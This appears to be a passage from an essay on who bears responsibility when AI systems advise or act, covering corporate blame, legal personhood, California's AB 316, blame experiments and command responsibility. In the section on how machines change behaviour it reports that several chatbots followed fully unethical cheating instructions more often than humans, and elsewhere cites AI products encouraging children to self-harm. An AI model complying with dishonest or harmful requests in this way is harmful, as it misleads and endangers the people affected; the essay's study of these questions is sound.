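A model's explanation can still be useful. List discusses a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka to fit AI systems with an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder. If a chatbot summarised such a record accurately, the families could learn a great deal about how the clinic came to be on the list. If the chatbot also acknowledged mistakes only when it had made them, and reliably behaved differently afterwards, it would be answering for its conduct in a modest sense. It would not be accountable in Bovens's sense unless some institution could also impose consequences that mattered to it.

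### The comparison with companies

The strongest case for blaming machines starts with companies, which we already blame even though they feel nothing. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Pettit uses the case to argue that we should hold the company itself responsible, and List agrees.

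They mean this literally, not as another way of blaming the managers. A company can reach a decision that none of its managers supports. Suppose three managers of a ferry company must decide whether a ship should sail. They agree that it should sail only if the doors are safe, the crew is rested and the sea is calm enough, and the company's rules require a majority vote on each question.

| | Doors safe? | Crew rested? | Sea calm enough? | Should the ship sail? |
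|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ship sails, although every manager thinks it should stay in port. Each of them contributed to the decision, and whoever wrote the rules bears some responsibility, but only the company judged that it was safe to sail. List (2019) concludes in *Group Responsibility* that an organised group's responsibility cannot always be reduced to that of its members.

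A company can also respond to moral reasons, for example through an ethics committee or a compliance department. Pettit calls such an organisation "conversable", meaning that outsiders can challenge its conduct and get reasons in reply. List then suggests that a company is itself a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If a company can be responsible, he sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not be. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy goes further, saying in a passage quoted by Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) that it would be unreasonable for criminal law to cover companies but not AI systems, which imitate human attributes much better. However, this resemblance matters only if it extends to the capacities that make blame appropriate.

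The obvious reply is that a company is made up of people whom blame can affect. A fine costs the ferry company's owners money, bad publicity embarrasses its managers, and the relatives of the dead can confront its chairman. Any of these may lead someone to change the procedures. If the families blame a targeting system, their blame has no effect until it reaches the people who own or operate the system, and those people are then the ones answering for it.

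List anticipates part of this reply. He says that even if a company's ability to respond to reasons comes from its members, an AI system's could come from something else. This is probably possible, but he does not claim that any existing system has the ability, and he accepts that people make up a company but usually only cause an AI system to exist. He also limits his argument to systems that make important decisions by themselves, and allows that weaker ones may be just advanced tools. On his account, even if a machine were fully responsible, humans would remain responsible to the extent that they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. These people could include the general, officials at the ministry that bought the targeting software and the supplier's engineers.

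The comparison is easier to assess with a distinction from international relations theory between human, institutional and synthetic moral agents.

| Kind of agent | Example | What lets it bear duties | Can it suffer? | Is it made of people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | A general | Most adults can reflect on their reasons and act on them | Yes | It is a person |
| Institutional | A state or a company | Procedures for deciding, reviewing and acting as a unit | No, but its members can | Yes |
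| Synthetic | None yet | It would have to evaluate and revise its own programming | Presumably not | No |

A synthetic agent might not behave well, because if it could really choose its own principles, it could choose bad ones. Soldiers and states sometimes hold back out of sympathy for the enemy, concern for their reputation, or the hope that the enemy will do the same. A machine that felt nothing and belonged to no society might have none of these motives. For now, the more likely danger is that a leader treats a tool as a colleague and feels less responsible as a result. Nicholas Carroll writes on the Australian defence website The Forge that machines can assist with decisions "but they cannot bear responsibility". This is a sound rule for an officer today, although List's argument gives some reason to doubt that it will always be true.

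List proposes that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives take full responsibility for it. Da Silva (2022) replies in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because there are other ways to check quality. He adds that transferring responsibility to representatives works only if existing principles of group responsibility already justify it. If he is right, we need no special theory of machine blame to conclude that the army that adopted the targeting system should answer for the result.

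### Legal personhood

A legal person is an entity that can hold rights or duties under the law, whether or not it is capable of guilt. For example, New Zealand has made a river a legal person, but few people think the river can deserve blame.

Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked whether an AI could be a legal person. He called the question "only theoretical" because no program at the time was capable enough for a court to consider it seriously. One of his test cases was an AI serving as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. A trustee has to invest money, keep accounts and compensate for certain losses. Liability in this role can be separated from culpability, because an insurer could pay for the losses whether or not the trustee was capable of guilt.

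In 2017, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Critics objected that manufacturers would use such persons to protect themselves from liability. Legal scholars pointed to the International Tin Council, which several states created to manage the price of tin. It ran up large debts and became insolvent when the price collapsed in 1985. The English courts refused to make the member states pay because the creditors had made their contracts with the Council.

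The earlier model of checking shows how an electronic person could have the same effect. With the original numbers, a company that bears all the harm will make a check that costs 4, because the check saves 10 on average. Suppose the company makes its AI system a legal person, gives it a fund of 300, and owes nothing beyond that. An uncaught error then costs the company 300 instead of 1,000, so a check saves only 3 on average and the company stops checking. Checking would pay for itself only if the fund held at least 400.

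List replies that directors can be personally responsible even though their company is a legal person, and that the law could require insurance. Both points are correct, but neither requires the machine to be a person. Drivers have to insure against the damage their cars do, even though cars aren't legal persons. Courts can hold a company's owners liable for its debts but rarely do, and an AI system might eventually operate without an identifiable owner. The objection seems decisive until electronic persons offer some benefit that insurance doesn't.

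Lawmakers have mostly reached the same conclusion. In 2020 the European Parliament stated that AI systems have no legal personality. Several American states, including Idaho and Utah, have passed what Liebman (2026) calls "nonpersonhood statutes", which deny personhood to AI and usually also to animals and natural features such as rivers. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and place responsibility for their harms on people such as their owners and developers. Although a legislature can decide who must pay for those harms, its declaration can't determine whether a machine is conscious.

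Courts have so far dealt with narrower questions. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the author of a copyrighted work must be human, partly because the statute assumes that authors can own property and have lifespans. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard a complaint from Jake Moffatt, who had relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from Air Canada's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02.

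### California's AB 316

In October 2025 California enacted Assembly Bill 316, which bars arguments of the kind Air Canada made. Since 1 January 2026, civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not defend themselves by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) cites cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves, so Krell, the bill's author, seems to have been thinking mainly of consumer products. But the word "used" is broad enough to include an executive who follows a system's advice.

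Suppose a landlord in California postpones repairs to a balcony because an AI system rated it safe, and the balcony collapses under a tenant. California law doesn't let the landlord escape liability by saying that the system reached its rating without human involvement. The law removes only that defence, so the tenant still has to prove her case. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants also keep any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of another person or entity. The landlord could argue that an earthquake would have brought the balcony down anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that the supplier had concealed a known defect.

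California makes a defendant pay for a victim's pain and distress only in proportion to his share of the fault. If a jury values the tenant's suffering at $1 million and finds the landlord 30 percent at fault and the supplier 70 percent, they owe her $300,000 and $700,000. If the jury could assign 60 percent of the fault to the AI system and divided the rest in the same ratio, the landlord would owe $120,000 and the supplier $280,000, and nobody would pay the remaining $600,000. A defendant might still try to shift fault to the system by calling it another "entity", but that would probably fail because it amounts to the defence that the law forbids.

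The law explicitly lists the remaining defences in response to an objection from business groups. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) reports that TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even where it was relevant to causation or to someone else's fault. Senators amended the bill in September to clarify that such evidence was still allowed. The same analysis found no example of a defendant who had won with the forbidden defence, so the law may change few verdicts. The law does not apply to criminal trials or courts martial.

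The best defence left to someone who relied on AI advice may be that the harm was unforeseeable, because this defence resembles the knowledge condition for culpability. It would be much more likely to succeed for a landlord who had seen good evidence that the system rated balconies accurately than for one who had never asked whether it did.

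## How people assign and feel responsibility when a machine advises

Even though California can stop a landlord from telling a court that his software acted by itself, his tenants may still blame the software. Psychologists and economists study how people assign responsibility through experiments in which participants either judge another person's decision or make one with a machine's help and report how responsible they feel. Much of this research is older than the AI systems that generals and executives now use, and many of the machines in it act by themselves instead of giving advice.

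Several of the studies measure effect size with Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Judging a military strike

In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz ran three surveys about an imaginary missile strike on a terrorist compound. The strike would endanger a child, but cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI, depending on the version. Only 72 percent of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, and only 51 percent about the drone. Of those willing to judge the machines, more than 80 percent thought the strike should go ahead, and they applied the same standard to the human.

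Participants blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but did not show this pattern when judging the machines. The researchers suggested that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, so his superiors' approval helped justify the launch. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reviews other dilemmas, in which people have tended to blame humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful inaction. Military authority may therefore change whom people blame. Software has no authority to order a strike, so its recommendation might not protect a general from blame as a superior's approval protected the pilot.

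Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's story about surrendering soldiers into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. A General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of soldiers who are surrendering. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, a fictional AI system able to make its own decisions. All participants then rated the pilot's and the general's responsibility from 1 to 7.

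People thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less responsible than Woods (d = 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany). American and German participants still rated the machine's responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, though Sparrow had expected people to balk at holding it morally responsible. Participants also held General Smith more responsible when he had sent EMEX2 (d = 0.58 in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany). The average rating for pilot and general together hardly changed, so people seem to have assigned the general the responsibility they did not give the machine.

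Kneer and Christen think this supports Danaher's prediction that people will want to blame someone even when a machine caused the harm. It does so only partly, because they asked who was responsible, not whether anyone should suffer for it. General Smith also never approved the bombing. If EMEX2 had only recommended the soldiers as a target and he had accepted, he would have had Woods's role as well as his own, and people would presumably have blamed him more.

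### Judging someone who took advice

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied an AI assistant that only gives information. In their imaginary scenario, a driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while a car with right of way approaches. The assistant communicates by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, it is either on or off, and the cars either crash or don't. Each of 746 workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk read one version and rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. Another 194 read about a crash in a car with an ordinary warning device instead of an AI.

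| Situation | Change in the driver's rating when the device was on | Change in the device's rating when it was on |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | 28 points lower (d = 0.54) | 47 points higher (d = 0.95) |
| AI assistant, no crash | 43 points lower (d = 0.95) | 137 points higher (d = 3.49) |
| Ordinary device, crash | 17 points lower (d = 0.39) | 14 points lower (d = 0.29) |

Participants gave the AI assistant some responsibility even though most described it as a tool. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. They also gave it far more credit for a safe outcome than blame for a crash. After a crash, they rated the driver's responsibility 68 points above the assistant's, but when the driver avoided one, they rated the two about equally. This resembles Simpson's view that a commander who follows a reliable system deserves less praise as well as less blame.

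Longin and colleagues conclude that responsibility is shared only when the device uses AI. The evidence for half of this conclusion is strong, since the AI's rating rose after a crash and the ordinary device's did not. The evidence that only AI reduces the driver's responsibility is weaker. The 17-point fall in the driver's rating with the ordinary device was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but its plausible range (6 to 29 points) overlaps considerably with the range for the fall with the AI (17 to 38 points). People may excuse a driver slightly for relying on any warning system.

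*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) compared the effects of AI and human advice in an experiment where participants could, at a cost to themselves, punish people who had behaved selfishly. Participants punished selfish people less when an adviser had recommended selfishness than when there was no advice, and more when an adviser had recommended generosity. They thought people who followed selfish advice were more responsible if it came from an AI than if it came from a human, but did not punish them any differently.

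By analogy, people may treat a general more leniently if his system recommended the strike on the clinic, and more harshly if he ordered the strike despite the system's warning. The difference is reasonable, because the warning would have told him something the recommendation did not. People might also say he was more responsible for following software than for following a staff officer, without wanting a heavier sentence.

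### Punishment for delegating to a machine

In Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), *Hiding Behind Machines*, people who handed a whole task to a machine were punished less when it failed. The experiment had 149 participants at a German university in 2019. They solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. The delegate was another person for 76 participants and a simple algorithm for the other 73. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

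Participants then decided how much to add to or take from the pay of the person whose choice affected them, up to 40 units (€4). They set an amount for each possible choice and result before learning what had happened. When the result was bad, they gave an average of 8.53 units to someone who had relied on their own work and 12.96 to someone who had delegated to the algorithm. The difference, about 44 cents, was statistically significant (p = 0.041). This p-value corresponds to a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation of the differences. Delegating to another person made almost no difference, with averages of 7.29 and 8.26 units.

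Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers may escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people, but they did not directly test the difference between the two. After a bad result, the average was 12.96 for delegating to the algorithm and 8.26 for delegating to a person. Given the spread of answers, that difference of 4.70 units is only about 1.2 standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. All of these averages were also rewards rather than punishments. The experiment gives some evidence that people are kinder to someone who used a machine than to someone who failed alone, but little evidence that a machine protects a decision-maker better than a subordinate does.

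The participants didn't seem to expect any such protection. The share who delegated was 56 percent with the algorithm and 46 percent with the person, not a significant difference. They delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. A chief executive who has seen competitors survive scandals by blaming their software might delegate to avoid blame.

### The moral crumple zone

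The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the injustice of blaming people who operate automated systems over which they had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she names these people after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. But by taking the blame, they protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and much of the news coverage concentrated on this serious mistake. But the pilots had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, partly because the autopilot normally did it. The stall warning also stopped when the measured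 speed fell very low and started again when the nose came down, so lowering the nose could seem wrong even though it was the right action. Elish argues that the automation helped to create the conditions for the mistake, while most of the blame fell on the pilots.

Some experiments support her. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), asked people about imaginary cars in which a human and a machine share control. When both made an error that killed a pedestrian, people blamed the machine less than the human. People also blamed Kneer and Christen's general more when an AI pilot bombed the soldiers than when a human pilot did, although he had ordered neither to do so.

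Longin and colleagues' participants, however, held the driver less responsible when an AI assistant was on, and Feier and colleagues cite studies by Daniel Shank and others in which people faulted humans who monitored an AI less than humans who worked alone. These results don't refute Elish, because a moral crumple zone exists if a person gets more blame than their control justifies, even if they would have gotten more without the machine. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to vary how much control the person had and measure whether blame fell when control did.

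Short written stories also leave out some of what Elish describes. After a real accident, journalists, investigators and company lawyers influence which facts the public hears first, whereas study participants read a neutral paragraph about an imaginary driver. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. But people's anger extended beyond her. Feier and colleagues mention that some Arizonans attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the crash.

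*Who is controlling whom?*, a paper on AI in security, argues that soldiers who keep the final decision could become "moral scapegoats" for the AI's mistakes, and describes this as a possible trade-off for better decisions. Simpson's operator, who holds down a button while a gun fires at 1,000 drones, would be an extreme example. A general who had an evening to study his list had more control than she did, so some of the blame he receives may be fair.

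### AI as a scapegoat for companies

A company might instead blame the software, especially if the software seems human. Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024) tested this with scenarios based on real incidents. People who saw more of a human mind in an AI blamed it more. A human-like AI also reduced the company's share of blame when participants had to divide a fixed total among everyone involved, but not when they rated each party separately. The reduction may therefore have occurred only because any blame added to the AI had to be taken from someone else.

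Whether people divide a fixed total of blame or judge each party separately could matter in court and in politics. Jurors who divide fault by percentage are in a similar position to participants with a fixed total, so any fault they assign to the software reduces the company's share. A company would therefore have a reason to give its system a name and a personality, which could lead jurors to blame the system more. Voters, however, can be as angry as they like with both the company and the software.

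In an ongoing American lawsuit, families of deceased patients allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm, nH Predict, to deny care that doctors had approved. They say the company knew that 90 percent of its denials were wrong and counted on few patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every decision. This defence puts responsibility on people rather than on the software. The company's description may be fair if the reviewers had time to disagree with the tool and could do so without penalty. Otherwise, they would be a "moral crumple zone", people who take the blame for a system they had little control over.

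Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, use this case to argue that institutions should not dismiss public anger at AI as scapegoating. They agree that an AI cannot be morally responsible, but think complaints about it can help investigators find out what went wrong. If people complain that they can't understand how a system works, its designers may have explained too little. If they complain that nobody could overrule it, the organisation may have given it too much authority. If they say it should never have been allowed to do something, the designers or regulators may have broken a widely shared norm.

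This seems useful for the chief executive with three hundred dismissals to approve. Suppose several dismissed workers say their managers told them the system wouldn't accept a change to a score. The board could check whether managers had a way to change scores and whether anyone ever used it. The complaints alone wouldn't prove that managers couldn't intervene, because the managers might have had full power to do so and found it easier to blame the computer.

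### How responsible deciders feel

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people feel less responsible for a decision when AI support restricts their options. They analysed answers from 274 people recruited online, who supervised an autonomous delivery drone in ten short simulated flights. In each flight the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.

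In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how much they agreed that they were responsible for the crash. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The number of available actions accounts for about 36 percent of the variation in the ranked ratings, a large effect. People with one action also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. Ratings of the AI's responsibility varied much less between the groups, and ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

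Faas and colleagues infer that designers can remove bad options without weakening the sense of responsibility, as long as some meaningful choice remains. The tenth flight suggests a more worrying interpretation, that the mere appearance of choice can make people feel more responsible. None of the available actions could have saved the drone, so people with six options had no more control over the crash than people with one, yet they felt more responsible for it. An organisation could exploit this by giving its staff two buttons that both lead to the same result. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

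People given one action could still reject it, but they did so in only about 3 percent of decisions. The general is in a similar position when he can only sign the whole list or refuse it. In this experiment, the restriction improved safety only when it left people no meaningful choice. People given one action made better decisions in the first nine flights, but reducing six options to two brought no significant improvement.

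Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk to others nearby. The cadets worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult situations, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one.

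The researchers also measured the cadets' sense of agency indirectly. When people press a key and then hear a tone, they usually judge the delay to be shorter if they pressed the key voluntarily. Psychologists treat this shortening as a sign that people experience the result as their own doing, although some think it only reflects a belief about cause and effect. By this measure, the cadets' sense of agency was greater in morally difficult situations than in easier ones. This is consistent with their lower ratings of responsibility, because a person can be very aware of acting and still think that someone else shares responsibility for it.

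Human orders can weaken the sense of agency too. In *Only giving orders?*, a 2018 study without AI, some participants took actions that could lead to an electric shock. By the same measure of perceived delay, they had less sense of agency when they followed another person's orders than when they chose freely. The people who gave the orders had no more sense of agency when the other person had to obey than when that person was free to choose. If commanders react similarly, they may feel some distance from what their subordinates do even without a machine in between.

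In Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel's *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2019), participants decided jointly with either another person or a simple computer program how to divide money with someone who had no say. They felt about as responsible and as guilty with the program as with a person. They made slightly fewer selfish choices with the program, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unlike a current chatbot, the program could not argue for a selfish choice or offer to justify it afterwards.

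### How machines change what people do

Delegating to a machine can make people behave worse as well as feel less responsible. In experiments published in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues let participants earn more by misreporting the outcome of a die roll. Nearly all were honest when they reported it themselves, but they cheated more when they delegated the reporting to a machine. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, more than 80 percent cheated when they only had to set a goal, and fewer did when they had to set explicit rules. Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism* gives the total as 13 experiments with over 8,000 people.

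Someone who gives a machine a goal can ask for a dishonest result without describing the dishonesty. A chief executive could similarly tell a system to cut staff costs as fast as possible and leave it to identify people on sick leave as the easiest to dismiss. The researchers also found that GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 followed fully unethical instructions more often than human agents did. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often, but that would not change the participants' willingness to ask.

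These participants delegated an action, whereas someone who takes advice still has to act. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports a related experiment in which people divided money with a recipient and could involve an AI. Those who involved it gave the recipient significantly less and tended to regard the AI as more responsible. The AI may have made selfishness easier, or people who already wanted to keep the money may have used the AI and then found it convenient to call it responsible.

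AI advice can also change people's decisions when they have no selfish motive. Tossell and colleagues had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which saving every civilian would result in about 6 million deaths in total, while sacrificing the civilians to save every soldier would result in about 4 million. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answers, as did ten of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answers again.

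The robot therefore seems to have had about as much influence as the human, though the groups were so small that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their minds just because someone asked them again. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, by contrast, AI that helped people interpret a scene made no significant difference to whether they chose to shoot. Those situations were straightforward, and participants felt confident in what they could see for themselves. A general reading about a distant building can't look at it, so his situation is closer to that of the cadets whom Salatino and colleagues tested in morally difficult situations.

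### Why the results conflict

The findings disagree partly because the machine acts in some studies and advises in others. In Kneer and Christen's study, people held a general more responsible when an AI acted under his command, while in Longin and colleagues' study, they held a driver less responsible when an AI assisted him. The two studies also used different comparisons. The AI pilot replaced a human pilot who could have taken most of the blame, but the driver's assistant replaced nobody, so people could assign it some of the responsibility that would otherwise have been the driver's. Other results fit the same pattern fairly well.

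| Comparison | Effect on the human's responsibility |
|---|---|
| AI pilot instead of a human pilot | Onlookers held the commander more responsible |
| AI adviser instead of a human adviser | Onlookers held the selfish decider more responsible but did not punish him more |
| Machine partner instead of a human partner | Deciders felt about equally responsible |
| AI assistant instead of no assistance | Onlookers held the driver less responsible |
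| AI support instead of none | Cadets felt less responsible |

If this explanation is right, a minister who replaces her analysts with an AI system may get more blame when a decision fails, because no analyst is left to share it, while one who has always decided alone may get less after she starts consulting a chatbot. None of the experiments here tested both comparisons with the same decision, so the explanation remains a guess.

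The seriousness of the harm may matter too. Feier and colleagues' participants lost a small payment at worst, and on average still rewarded the people who had failed them. Families who have lost a child would be unlikely to react so mildly. The studies about deaths asked participants to rate imaginary events in which they had nothing at stake. The studies with real money measured what people would do, but researchers can't ethically make the harm anything like that of a missile strike. What people say about responsibility may also poorly predict whom they would punish, as the experiment on selfish advice found.

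The largest uncertainty is whether these findings apply to leaders themselves. The military participants were mostly young cadets, with an average age of 19 in Tossell and colleagues' study, and many of the others were online workers or students. None of these experiments put a serving general or the head of a large company in charge of a real decision. Such people have long experience of authority, and staff who can question a recommendation. They may feel more responsible than a volunteer watching a drone on a screen. They also have careers and reputations to protect, so an inquiry could not take what they said about their sense of responsibility at face value.

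## Commanders and the law of command responsibility

Military law has its own tests for whether a general must answer for a strike that an AI system recommended, regardless of how responsible he feels. The best known is command responsibility, which makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Lawyers developed the doctrine to deal with massacres and the abuse of prisoners, and it is poorly suited to mistakes in a target list. Yet officials often seem to have it in mind when they promise that a commander will always be accountable for military AI.

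### The elements of the doctrine

Suppose guards at a prison camp beat prisoners to death, and the colonel who runs the camp neither ordered the beatings nor took part. A court can still convict him if it finds that the guards committed crimes, that he had effective control over them, that he knew or had a duty to know about the crimes, and that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or punish the guards.

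Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Rank doesn't prove effective control. If the guards obey only a local militia leader, the colonel lacks it and the militia leader may have it, even though he holds no rank. If the colonel does have control and hears that the guards are planning a beating, he must stop it. If he hears about it only afterwards, he must investigate the guards or report them to someone who can. The court has to find that the colonel neglected a duty of his own, so this differs from vicarious responsibility, in which a person answers for another's act because of his position alone.

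### From Yamashita to Bemba

Lawyers have argued most about how much the superior must know. General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines when Japanese troops murdered tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila in February 1945. An American military commission convicted him of failing to control his troops and sentenced him to death, although the prosecution had not proved that he ordered the killings. He said he had known nothing about them because he had lost contact with the units responsible. In 1946 the US Supreme Court refused to intervene, and the army hanged him less than three weeks later. Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote that a commander must take the measures within his power to control his troops. Justice Frank Murphy wrote in dissent that American forces had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's command and were now condemning him for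 the result.

It is still unclear whether the commission inferred Yamashita's knowledge from the scale of the atrocities or convicted him without it. Later treaties set out the knowledge requirement more carefully, first Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977 and then the 1998 Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC).

| Rule | Whom it covers | What the superior must have known |
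|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86 | Any superior | Knew of the crimes, or had information that should have enabled him to conclude that they were happening or about to happen |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(a) | Military commanders, and people who effectively act as commanders | Knew, or should have known in the circumstances |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | Other superiors, such as most civilian officials | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |

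If the colonel receives a list of unexplained injuries from the camp doctor, he probably has enough information to be liable under any of the military tests. If nobody tells him anything and he never asks, he may escape liability under Article 86, but the ICC could convict him because a commander should have asked. A civilian prisons minister would be liable only if she ignored something as plain as a report describing the beatings. The Rome Statute also requires that the crimes fell within her responsibility and resulted from her failure to control her subordinates properly. The usual reason for treating her more leniently is that soldiers, unlike civil servants, are under orders and military discipline all day.

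Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to make sure their troops know the law, and to stop and report breaches of it. An officer writing on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, bases commanders' accountability for AI advice partly on Articles 86 and 87. The officer observes that Australian commanders must exercise command responsibility for recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed" and can't fully audit. Under Article 87, these commanders should at least teach their staff that the duty to verify a target still applies when software recommends it.

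The ICC's most important decision on the doctrine made it harder to convict a distant commander. In 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba sent his Congolese militia into the Central African Republic to support the country's president. His soldiers murdered, raped and looted. The court convicted Bemba in 2016 and sentenced him to eighteen years in prison, but in 2018 an appeals chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had convicted him partly of acts outside the charges, and had given too little weight to the limits on what a commander in another country could investigate. They also held that he did not have to take every conceivable measure, and that judges should assess the measures he took by what he knew at the time.

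Critics feared that the judgment would reward commanders for staying away, but it would not necessarily help a commander who uses modern surveillance. Although distance made it harder for Bemba to question witnesses, it did not prevent anyone at Centcom from requesting a satellite photograph of Minab.

### Why an AI adviser is not a subordinate

The general with forty targets has effective control over his AI system in one sense, because he can reject its recommendations or stop using it. But the doctrine also requires a crime by a subordinate, and the system commits none when it lists the clinic as a barracks. International criminal courts try only human beings, and the war crime of attacking civilians requires a guilty state of mind. The doctrine also expects commanders to punish offenders so that they face justice and other soldiers see it, and the general can't punish an AI system in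 that way.

Command responsibility always depends on somebody else's crime. A staff officer who honestly and carefully prepared the same list as the software would commit no crime either, so the general would have nothing to prevent or punish. Command responsibility could still apply if a human subordinate used the system criminally, for instance by deliberately entering a clinic as a barracks, and the general should have noticed.

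In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, Chris Jenks, an American law professor, applies the doctrine to a hypothetical case. A human pilot and an AI-enabled aircraft each mistake a school for an enemy command post and attack it. Their commander knows this but sends both on further missions, where they again attack the wrong buildings. The military can prosecute the pilot but not the aircraft. Jenks considers the commander criminally liable if he knew or should have known that using either would break the law, and could have stepped in but did not. The same result seems right for a commander who keeps using an AI adviser after it has listed two clinics as barracks. With a machine, however, the commander's offence would be his own decision to use it again, not a failure to control a criminal subordinate.

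Jenks doubts that this test is fair to commanders who use systems that learn. A weapon may learn the wrong lesson from an enemy's trick, and some unpredictability is useful because the enemy can't anticipate it. Before the commander receives a system, other people have already decided how much risk it should take. One remedy he considers is what the lawyer Geoffrey Corn called procurement accountability. People who test a system would be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that it might mistake a school for a command post, and could have reduced the risk but did not. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen a system's first mistake, Jenks thinks nobody should be criminally liable for it, just as nobody is when a human makes an unforeseeable mistake. He asks people who dislike that result to explain why they accept it for humans.

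### The commander's own crime

A general who approves a strike is responsible for his own decision whether or not anyone else committed a crime. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. In 2021 the international lawyer Marta Bo examined whether people who use autonomous weapons could have the state of mind this crime requires. The answer depends largely on whether "intentionally" covers someone who knowingly takes a risk of hitting civilians or only someone who means to hit them, and most cases of AI advice depend on the same question.

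| The general's state of mind | Is it enough for the war crime of attacking civilians? |
|---|---|
| He knows the building is a working clinic and attacks it as his target | Yes |
| He knows the database is badly out of date, realises that the building may be a clinic, and signs without checking | Disputed |
| He never thinks about the age of the database, though a careful officer would have | No |
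| He checks properly and is still mistaken | No |

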